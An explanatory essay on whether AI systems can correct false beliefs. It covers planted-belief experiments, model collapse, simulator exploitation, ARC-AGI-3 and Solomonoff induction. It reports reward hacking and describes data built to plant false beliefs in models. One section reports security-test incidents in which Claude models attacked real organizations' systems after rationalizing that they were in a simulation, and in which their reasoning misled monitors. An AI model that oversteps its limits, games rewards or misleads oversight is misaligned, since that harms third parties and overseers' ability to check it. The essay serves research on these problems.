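People scored only 60 percent on the blog posts. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant here, because that benchmark concerns popular misconceptions. Nobody told the model which answers were true, yet the labels that fitted together best were mostly correct. Apparently the model had learned to distinguish the truth from what people commonly say, though it often failed to use that distinction when asked directly.

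Surface clues in TruthfulQA's answers may explain part of this result, because labels based on them would also be mutually predictable. They probably don't explain all of it, since classifiers that use only such clues score well below 90 percent. Wen and colleagues also could not check whether the Llama models had seen the tests during pretraining.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels in place of human preferences to train a larger system, an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding, where they suspect the human labels were better.

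ICM fails when the model has no concept that matches the task. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the algorithm to label the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. According to an early summary of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the method also does not work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labeled examples at once. The researchers later used a variant designed for longer inputs to train the assistant.

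A more worrying failure occurs when the model has several suitable concepts and truth is not the most prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on Llama models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One of these methods repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. It needs much less compute than ICM, which they did not test, and Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

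When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual correctness of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Given a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about the math, so a user without an answer key would have no sign that a method had failed.

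*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that explains both the successes and the failures. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, so the most coherent labels are those to which the model already assigns the highest probability as a set. The method can then do well to the extent that the model matches the process that produced its data. On this account, coherence helps a model use what it has learned more consistently and corrects a mistaken answer that conflicts with the rest. But a mistake that runs through the training data is part of the standard against which the method checks everything else. Researchers can plant a false belief in a model to test how well it has to fit with the model's other beliefs to survive.

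## False beliefs planted on purpose as a test of self-correction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently capable AI would eventually throw out a false belief that clashes with the rest of what it knows. Their example in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, which accompanies their book, is an AI whose developers want it to believe that the Earth is flat.

### Why a flat Earth would be hard to maintain

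They grant that the developers might succeed at first. If everything the AI read about the Earth's shape came from people who think it is flat, training could produce a chatbot that genuinely believes the Earth is flat. That belief becomes harder to maintain as the AI gets better at prediction, because the Earth's shape affects many other things, such as how ships disappear over the horizon and how long shadows are in different cities. To hide this evidence, the developers would have to keep the AI from learning about trigonometry, tides and hurricanes, which would severely limit its abilities.

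The world is too big to capture in a table of separate facts, so a capable AI needs general machinery for noticing inconsistencies, forming hypotheses and testing them. Removing that machinery would ruin the AI's other abilities, but if it stays, the AI will also apply it to the planted belief that the Earth is flat. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit helped overturn Newton's theory of gravity, and that a flat Earth conflicts with far more evidence than that.

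One anomaly they mention is that the distances between three cities don't behave like the sides of a triangle. But any three distances on a globe also fit a flat triangle, so distances alone can reveal the problem only with at least four places. Suppose the AI's data includes three places on the equator, each 10,000 km from the North Pole and about 13,300 km from each other. On a flat map, three evenly spaced points 10,000 km from the pole would be 10,000 × √3 ≈ 17,300 km apart, about 4,000 km too far. An AI with only the distances among the three places on the equator could not detect the error.

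The argument therefore works only if the false belief conflicts with much else that the system knows, as a belief in a flat Earth would and a mistake about a stranger's birthday wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a far-future civilization could build a superb predictor that believes in a flat Earth. They claim only that developers are unlikely to manage this in a superintelligence with anything like today's tools.

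### Planting a claim with 40,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, the closest experiment so far, Stewart Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and then tried to dislodge them. They planted the claims through synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of documents that such a world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents, which they added partly to stop Llama from bringing up the claim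 in unrelated conversations. They did this for 24 claims in four classes.

| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Reports of that event |
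| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

The classes range from claims that conflict with almost nothing to claims that conflict with a great deal, which is roughly the condition that varies in the flat-Earth argument.

### Three measures of belief depth

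Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth in three ways. The first is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. After planting the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. The researchers left out ambiguous answers. Llama used most of the planted claims, though it used egregious ones less reliably. The false law of gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

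When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it still repeated the claim when asked directly but used it less in other tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a weaker effect from synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, which changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behavior in related tasks.

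The second measure is whether the belief survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Most planted beliefs survived all of this, but some of the egregious ones did not.

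For example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment in August 2022 that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. A model finetuned on the opposite result still stated, after the warning, that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. A model that had only read the false result in its prompt gave the correct one after the same warning. Prompting had worked about as well as finetuning at getting models to use false claims in related tasks, so a model's wide use of a claim is weak evidence that it will keep asserting it after a warning.

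The model with the false law of gravity used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify that law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The third measure is whether the model's internal activity represents the claim as it represents true statements. The researchers trained a probe on the activity that ordinary true and false statements produce. For most planted claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. They then ran a harder test on a smaller Llama model in which they had planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained each probe to separate true from false across many subjects, including planted ones, and tested it on a subject left out of its training. These probes detected most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

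A probe that detects a planted claim may not be detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly relied on this. A model that seems to believe a planted claim may also be playing along, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns researchers not to assume that the belief is real. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues compared the finetuned models with one told to pretend to believe the claims. When a false answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model gave up subtle claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff much more often than the finetuned models did.

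### Longer reasoning and larger models

A model that knows enough to refute a planted claim might do so if given more time to think. To test this, Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the cutoff. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as telling it to think for up to 30 steps or preventing it from stopping early. Each time, they also told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent with other known facts.

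Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model switched between the true and false versions of a claim during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it usually moved from false to true on egregious claims and from true to false on more plausible ones. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself after that. That is very little reasoning compared with the 12 hours GPT-5.2 spent on the gluon formula. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives reasoning models no incentive to question firmly held beliefs, and that future training might provide one.

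Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the same six false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. The effect was strongest in GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, which was trained on synthetic conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train it on plain documents. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from the same amount of finetuning, so the ability that should help them find an error may also help them absorb it.

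Telling the models that the documents were false didn't help much either. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked.

How well a claim took hold depended mainly on how plausible it was to begin with. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer, in a choice between two, predicted the results on most measures with an R² near 0.6. Egregious claims also needed more varied training documents. For one of them, training on 2,000 documents repeated many times, instead of 40,000 different ones, cut belief on open-ended questions from 80 to 50 percent.

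### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires new training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each fact in the field before the document about it, and then tested the model on facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the false fact and never mentioned the field as its source.

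On simple questions, the belief rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The beliefs were weaker under pressure. When a user objected twice, citing reliable sources, the trained model still asserted the false fact at the end of 47 percent of conversations, compared with under 1 percent for the original model. Models finetuned on a single claim kept asserting it more often.

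Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity at a given point into the words it most favors. They counted how many of the top ten were words like "false" or "wrong". At the end of the field, the original model averaged 0.53 for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens showed almost no difference. Training also made such words rarer for false statements outside the field, so the model had apparently become worse at registering falsehood in its instructions generally.

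When a planted false belief is contradicted, a model can restore consistency by inventing another falsehood instead of giving up the belief. A small model called OLMo, given the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, was asked to explain why Apple's own history gives the company's founding as Cupertino in 1976. It attributed the confusion to a 2006 rebranding campaign that it had invented. The models of Slocum and colleagues also often found a way to keep the planted claim when the researchers pointed out that it conflicted with outside facts.

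Ordinary synthetic document finetuning also made models' beliefs about unrelated things less accurate. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average 0.8 percent chance of being real, and after finetuning on a single false claim, the average rose to 34 percent. According to the flat-Earth argument, the rest of a system's knowledge should count against a false belief, but here the training that planted the belief also made the rest less reliable.

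A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the false facts in about 90 percent of its answers but cited the field as the source in most cases. At most 20 percent of its answers counted as belief. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they have firmer knowledge and detect conflicts more easily. This is consistent with the results for GPT-4.1, since finetuning on a claim changes the model's stored knowledge of it, while a claim in the prompt competes with knowledge that is still there. Neither experiment tested the frontier models of 2026.

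### An old association that survived

A planted belief can pass these tests without replacing what the model learned earlier. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. Models that learn to cheat in training often start to misbehave in unrelated situations, perhaps because they associate cheating with bad character. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable largely prevents this.

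Jose and Stastny tested whether a planted belief would have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related contexts and defended the view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models without the planted belief. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across training runs, while the other models scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

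Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a link the model had no earlier reason to reject, did shape its later behavior as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association more predictably than override an old one. This somewhat supports the idea that beliefs depend on deeper mechanisms that finetuning doesn't change. However, the planted belief was about what is acceptable, so the result might differ for a claim about concrete or golf. The model had also become somewhat more prone to misbehave before it learned to cheat.

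### A model that writes its own answer key

None of these experiments let a model retrain itself on what it worked out. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) did this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* with a model of only 4 billion parameters. They taught it to read "at most 7" as "less than 7", then let it practice on counting tasks it wrote itself. The model also wrote programs to solve the tasks, a computer ran the programs to produce an answer key, and the model trained on whichever of its own answers matched the key.

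The computer ran every program correctly, but the programs contained the misreading. In the first round of one run, the key was consistent with the mistake on all 431 tasks the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model answered at most 3 percent of the test questions correctly. When a copy of the model without the planted error wrote the programs for the key, accuracy rose to between 23 and 58 percent, and one run reached 88 percent after six rounds.

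The same kind of practice did correct errors about the programming language Python. The original model often believed that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, which gives 54. Running a program reveals this because the model's beliefs don't affect Python's rounding rule. Running the code could not expose the model's mistake about "at most", because the model's beliefs affect how it translates that phrase into code.

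Even the successful corrections introduced a new error. As the model learned to include the limit, it increasingly also counted the next number above the limit when the limit itself was not in the list. After three rounds, between 18 and 38 percent of its answers to such questions were too high. The old misreading had led to the right answers on these questions, so a test limited to questions where it led to wrong answers would have missed the new error.

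### From planted claims to inherited errors

The experiments fit the flat-Earth argument in one respect, since claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the easiest to dislodge. But they don't show that conflict with other knowledge was the reason, because those claims also contradicted facts stated directly many times in the model's training data. A better test would compare two claims that are equally implausible to the model, one with many consequences and one with few. The first could be a false law of gravity, and the second a false birthday for Abraham Lincoln, which contradicts a well-known date but little else.

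The models had also learned the truth in pretraining, so they didn't have to discover it. When Llama identified the inverse-cube law as false, it may have remembered the inverse-square law from textbooks. The AI in the argument has read only flat-Earthers and must work out the Earth's shape from shadows and tides. Testing whether a model can do this would require pretraining data that left out the truth but kept the evidence for it, like the data for a vintage model built to rediscover a later theory.

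The results count more clearly against the idea that present models correct themselves whenever they can. Llama usually kept the subtle claims, even though it had the knowledge to refute many of them and opponents pointed out the contradictions. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since they grant that a version of ChatGPT might believe in a flat Earth. Their prediction is about systems that are much better at noticing and pursuing anomalies. The trend with model size so far doesn't support that prediction, though it covers only models up to 2025.

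Errors inherited from human records should be harder to find than planted ones. A planted claim is a single falsehood, and the researchers left the knowledge around it mostly intact, whereas an inherited error may have distorted that knowledge too. Some inherited errors may still be easier to correct, because few come with 40,000 consistent documents written to make them convincing.

Of the planted claims, those about events after the training cutoff are most like gaps in the human record. A model that has never read about the lane behind the bus depot may have learned nothing that conflicts with a map that omits it, in which case a general ability to detect anomalies wouldn't help. The researchers also knew which 24 claims they had planted, so they knew what to ask, what to debate and where to aim their probes, whereas nobody has a list of what human records left out.

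## What new observation adds, and what happens without it

Asking a model to review its beliefs adds no information about the world, and neither does training it on its own text. Developers do both, because real data can be scarce and a model can write as much text as they need. Machine-written text also enters training data by accident when people post it online. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes a web increasingly full of such text, which readers cannot tell from human writing.

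### Training on one's own output

Suppose one in 1,000 of the written directions to the town mentions the lane behind the bus depot. A model learns this rate exactly and writes 1,000 new sets of directions. The chance that none of them mentions the lane is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. If none does, a second model trained only on the new directions cannot learn that the lane exists, and neither can any later model trained only on the second model's output. If at least one does, there is a similar risk that the second model's directions will leave out the lane.

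In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this kind of decline widely known as model collapse. The bell curve is the simplest case. A program takes n measurements and fits a bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the measurements most probable. It then draws n samples from the fitted curve, throws the old data away and fits a new curve to the samples. Any sample lies a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance (the square of the standard deviation) tends to come out too small:

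expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, the expected loss of variance is 1 percent per round, so after 100 rounds about 37 percent remains on average (0.99^100). A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13 percent. The usual correction for the bias, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36 percent of its original value because the random errors multiply from round to round.

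The center of the curve also drifts. After 100 rounds, its standard error (the typical size of its error) is about 0.8 times the original standard deviation. The last curve is too narrow and in the wrong place, but someone who saw only that curve would take it for a precise measurement.

Real models have more sources of error than the bell-curve example. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three that build up over the rounds: chance in the sampling, limits on what the model can represent, and imperfect training. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. When only a tenth of each round's training data was fresh, the distribution of their output gradually spread out instead of narrowing. In the bell-curve example, the same tenth would hold the expected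 variance at about 95 percent of its true value, so that example is a poor guide to how much fresh data a real model needs.

### Keeping the original data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that nobody has to throw the old data away. Suppose the program adds each new batch of 100 samples to a pile that still contains the original 100 measurements, and fits its curve to the whole pile. When the pile holds k batches, the latest batch lowers the expected variance by a fraction of only 1/(100k²). These losses total less than 2 percent, however many rounds follow.

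The pile prevents the decline, but the extra samples add no information. After 100 batches the program has 10,000 values, and its estimate of the center has a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations. The standard error would have been 0.10 with the original 100 measurements alone, and 0.01 with 10,000 real measurements.

The pile has collapsed by the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur*, which is an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would have produced. Its expected squared error is about 160 times as large. The paper also mentions the common fear that models get worse with every cycle until they are useless, but that does not happen here.

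Other disagreements are about mathematics. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a study in which developers keep all the data but train each model on only a sample of it, and the error levels off. It also cites a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) summarizes the research as showing that stability depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the amount of training data changes. Even accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions, which the paper credits to Barzilai and Shamir (2025). Researchers disagree much less about training on synthetic data alone, which *Reviewing Model Collapse* says makes collapse inevitable.

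Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it. Filtering adds information if it uses something the model lacks, such as the result of running a program to see whether it crashes. A filter that shares the model's mistakes will keep the mistaken text and may remove the corrections. *Screening Collapse* cites a 2026 finding that biased selection can speed up collapse.

Old human text could keep the lane on the map, but it was written before the bridge became one-way. To learn about that change, a developer needs recent text, which is also the text most likely to come from a model.

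### Planning inside a faulty simulator

A system can also use its world model to try out actions before taking them. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to simulate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. These moves earned high scores in the simulation but failed in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation's flaws harder to exploit by adding randomness.

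Any planner that picks the best-looking option has this problem to some degree. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and a simulator estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The simulator will overestimate the best-looking plan by 3.2 on average. A longer search increases this overestimate, to an average of 4.9 with a million plans.

Planning can still be worthwhile. If the true values of the 1,000 plans vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking plan has a predicted value 4.6 above average and a true value 2.3 above average. But this assumes that the errors are random. A flaw in the model, such as monsters that do not shoot, can raise a plan's predicted value far more than any real skill would, and a thorough search is likely to find it.

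Chen and Zhu survey what current research does about this. One approach keeps the agent in situations the simulator has data on. A system called WHALE limits how far the agent's behavior can depart from the behavior in that data, and another, WM-VAE, penalizes unfamiliar states during planning. Such penalties help when the simulator's errors involve unfamiliar states. The false junction on Canal Street fits nearly all the recorded trips, so a penalty for unfamiliarity might not stop the agent from relying on it.

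Researchers can also build known physics into the simulator. PIN-WM includes the equations for how rigid bodies move, so training only has to estimate the physical quantities in them. Chen and Zhu warn that without such constraints, a model that keeps refining itself on its own simulations can end up simulating a world that is consistent but physically impossible, such as one without friction. For medicine, which has far fewer exact laws to build in, they suggest constraints such as the range of blood pressures a living patient can have.

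The remaining approach is to check the model against reality. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, proposes that agents practice mostly in a learned simulator and act in the real world only occasionally, and that developers use the real results to correct both the simulator and the agent. The idea goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm of 1991. Agents act in the real world so rarely because it is slow. A single action can take days if it means training a machine learning model, and checking a scientific idea can take months. But Yang notes that hand-built scientific simulations often diverge from experiments because the real process includes complications that nobody modeled, so occasional real tests are hard to do without.

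A planner that exploits the simulator's errors makes those tests more informative, because its plans rely on the places where the simulator is most wrong in the planner's favor. One real game is enough to show that the monsters do shoot. Discovering an error this way does little harm in a video game, but it would be unacceptable in a hospital, where the failed plan could harm a patient.

### What makes an observation independent

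An observation is independent if its errors do not depend on what the model has learned or on the record it learned from. If a source would have given the same answer whether or not a claim was true, its answer is not evidence for or against the claim, as with the log of the two lamps.

Web search often returns more of the same record the model learned from. Suppose a model searches for whether the water in the town is a canal or a river, and finds ten pages on which residents write "canal". People in the town call it that whichever it is, so the pages don't help settle the question, and some may even be the output of other models. Search is much more useful for things that changed after the training cutoff, such as the traffic rules on the bridge, because a council notice about the new rules would not exist if the rules had not changed.

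Running code or checking a proof gives an answer that does not depend on what anybody believes. A program could check the recorded trips to see whether any car turned from Canal Street into High Street. The weak point is translating the question into code, as with the model that misread "at most 7". Even a perfect proof checker also has no information about whether the bridge is one-way.

Sensors do provide that kind of information. Phones in cars record where the cars go. These readings have errors, such as those caused by signals bouncing off tall buildings, but the errors have nothing to do with what residents call the water. A good encyclopedia is probably right more often than a cheap sensor, but the sensor's readings can contradict a mistake that all the encyclopedia's sources share.

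However, a model's output can determine what new data is collected. If the app never sends anyone down the lane, a million recorded trips may contain nothing about it because the app left it out. Chen and Zhu describe a more serious version, in which a medical model trained on biased records predicts worse outcomes for some groups of patients because of past inequality rather than biology. If clinics then gave those patients less treatment, their later records would seem to confirm the prediction.

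In a controlled experiment, someone chooses what to change by a rule that depends on neither what the model has learned nor the circumstances of the case. For the lane, sending one driver is enough. The imaginary hospital needs a trial, because its charts fit both a harmful drug and a useless one, and no number of extra charts could show which it is. Suppose doctors toss a coin for each of 400 patients to decide who gets the drug. If the drug is harmful, about 25 percent of those who take it will survive, against 40 percent of the others. If it is useless, about 44 percent of both groups will. In a trial of this size, a gap of 15 points is more than three times its standard error, so the trial can distinguish the two possibilities.

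Assigning treatment by coin flip works because nothing about a patient, recorded or hidden, affects how the coin lands. But a trial of a harmful drug can kill patients, and each trial tests only one question. Most of a model's beliefs will never be tested in a trial, so how much a system can correct through observation also depends on how well it chooses what to test.

### Learning unfamiliar games by acting

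The ARC Prize Foundation built a benchmark to test this ability, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each of its 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can use at most a few keys and click on cells, but gets no instructions and is not told the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and recognizable objects, and tried to avoid similarities with existing games, so what a model has read gives it little direct help. They kept only games that at least two of ten ordinary people solved completely the first time they saw them.

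The score rewards players who learn from few actions. For each level that an agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap for agents that are faster than people. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25 percent. Later levels count for more, because they combine rules that the player should have learned earlier.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then examined 160 recordings of two newer models that did no better. The models often identified what an action did but not the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to paint the required pattern.

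The models' training also hindered them. They repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what a click did. The level was forgiving enough for the theory to work, and this success strengthened Opus's false belief. When the theory failed on the second level, Opus kept it and never recovered.

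An observation also helps little if the system loses track of it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In one game in which no leading model had passed the first level, Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI's own harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

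GPT-6 Astra made the largest advance. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, it scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent on a second harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning. There, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Its notes recorded, in a compact, algebra-like form, where objects were, how they interacted and which steps should come next. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program for one game that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

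This is strong evidence that a frontier system can now work out the rules of a small unfamiliar world from its own experiments, which the best systems could hardly do six months earlier. However, a developer could train a model on huge numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. It now keeps the scored games private and makes them unlike the public ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

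The games are also much easier to learn from than the real world. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed goals and involve no chance, so an action always has the same effect in the same situation. Many games also have an undo key. In a laboratory, the same experiment can give different results when repeated, and a failed one may take a month and use up the only sample.

### Taking the real internet for a simulation

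A system may have good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models took the real systems for part of the exercise.

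The three models made different errors. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet and noted that its plan would then be unacceptable, but it reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the scene. A model whose training data ends earlier may well find the current date suspicious, so a correct reading can seem to support a false belief. An internal research model also assumed that what it found was part of the exercise, but it stopped when it realized that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but continued, in some runs because it assumed that the company was part of the test.

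The instructions gave the models good reason to believe at first that they were in a simulation, but that belief should not survive much contrary evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 99.9 percent probability to being in a simulation, then encounters several independent signs, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Three signs bring the odds to about even, and five make the real internet about 100 times as likely as a simulation. If the model instead treats every sign as just as likely in a good simulation, no number of signs will change the probability. Anthropic points out that such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target alone would not have been clear evidence.

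In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that revised the first explanation and added a fourth incident, from January. The company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to notice signs that the system was real, which suggests that a model could recognize the evidence, at least if it had not already spent hours on the task.

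Mythos 5 may not have strongly believed that it was in a simulation. The researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then let the model continue. It became more willing to admit that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A belief should affect what a system does, but this one apparently made little difference. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Anthropic calls its behavior reckless as well as biased.

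The research model's case looks more like a real error about the world. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was genuine and concluded that it was a complete replica, although most of its evidence suggested otherwise. Its later change of mind may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns from earlier points.

The false account also misled new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning afterward and look for sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed. The monitors got their information about the situation from the model they were checking, so they were not independent observers.

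Anthropic has since tested newer models in a reconstruction of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The latter two did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show whether they would recognize the real internet.

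## What much greater intelligence would change

Claude Mythos 5 reasoned badly about evidence that it was on the real internet. A better reasoner would presumably make fewer such mistakes. Some writers think a superintelligence could even work out most of what it needed to know from very little evidence.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky (2008) makes this case with a story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars start to flicker, one every second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. Read as ones and zeros, the flickers form a grid of about 4.2 million bits. A second, slightly different grid arrives ten years later, then a third. Physicists work out that the grids show objects moving in five-dimensional space, and by the fifth grid they can predict what comes next. Their descendants eventually infer the senders'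 psychology and outwit them.

Yudkowsky argues that even these people use their data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that one more bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But this limit is loose, because a theory with a starting probability of one in a million needs only about 20 ideally informative bits to reach even odds, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

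But in the same story, two theories of the first grid remained after ten years of study, the five-dimensional space and a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule). The first 128 bits of the second grid ruled out the leading automaton theories, and the third grid forced a major revision of the surviving theory. An ideal reasoner might have chosen correctly from the first grid alone, but only if something in it favored one theory.

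### The ideal predictor and its error bound

Yudkowsky's standard for ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method assigns a starting weight of 2^−L to every computer program of length L bits that could generate a stream of bits, so shorter programs count for more. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the bits arrive, and predicts the next bit by taking the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

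Solomonoff proved a striking bound on its mistakes. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process, then

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

where the error at each step is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that the next bit is 1. The true program starts with a weight of 2^−K, so the method gives any stretch of data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true program gives it. Its total loss, measured as in pretraining, can therefore exceed the true program's by at most K ln 2. The squared error at each step is at most half of the expected extra loss at that step, which gives the formula.

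With K = 1,000, the total squared error is at most about 347 over any number of predictions. Over a million predictions, the average squared error is below 0.00035, so a typical predicted probability is off by less than 0.02.

The bound does not limit when the errors occur, and each squared error is at most 1, so the bound alone would allow the method to be completely wrong about the first 346 bits. K has to cover everything that shapes the stream. For the webcam, that includes the camera, the light and the apple as well as the law of gravity, so K is much larger than the length of the equations. K also depends on the programming language. General relativity would be very short in a language with a built-in command for it.

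No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It would have to determine which of infinitely many programs ever produce output, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. A real superintelligence could only approximate the method, and the bound does not apply to approximations.

The bound also assumes that some program can calculate the true process's probabilities. This may be the easiest assumption to accept, since scientists already simulate much of known physics on computers.

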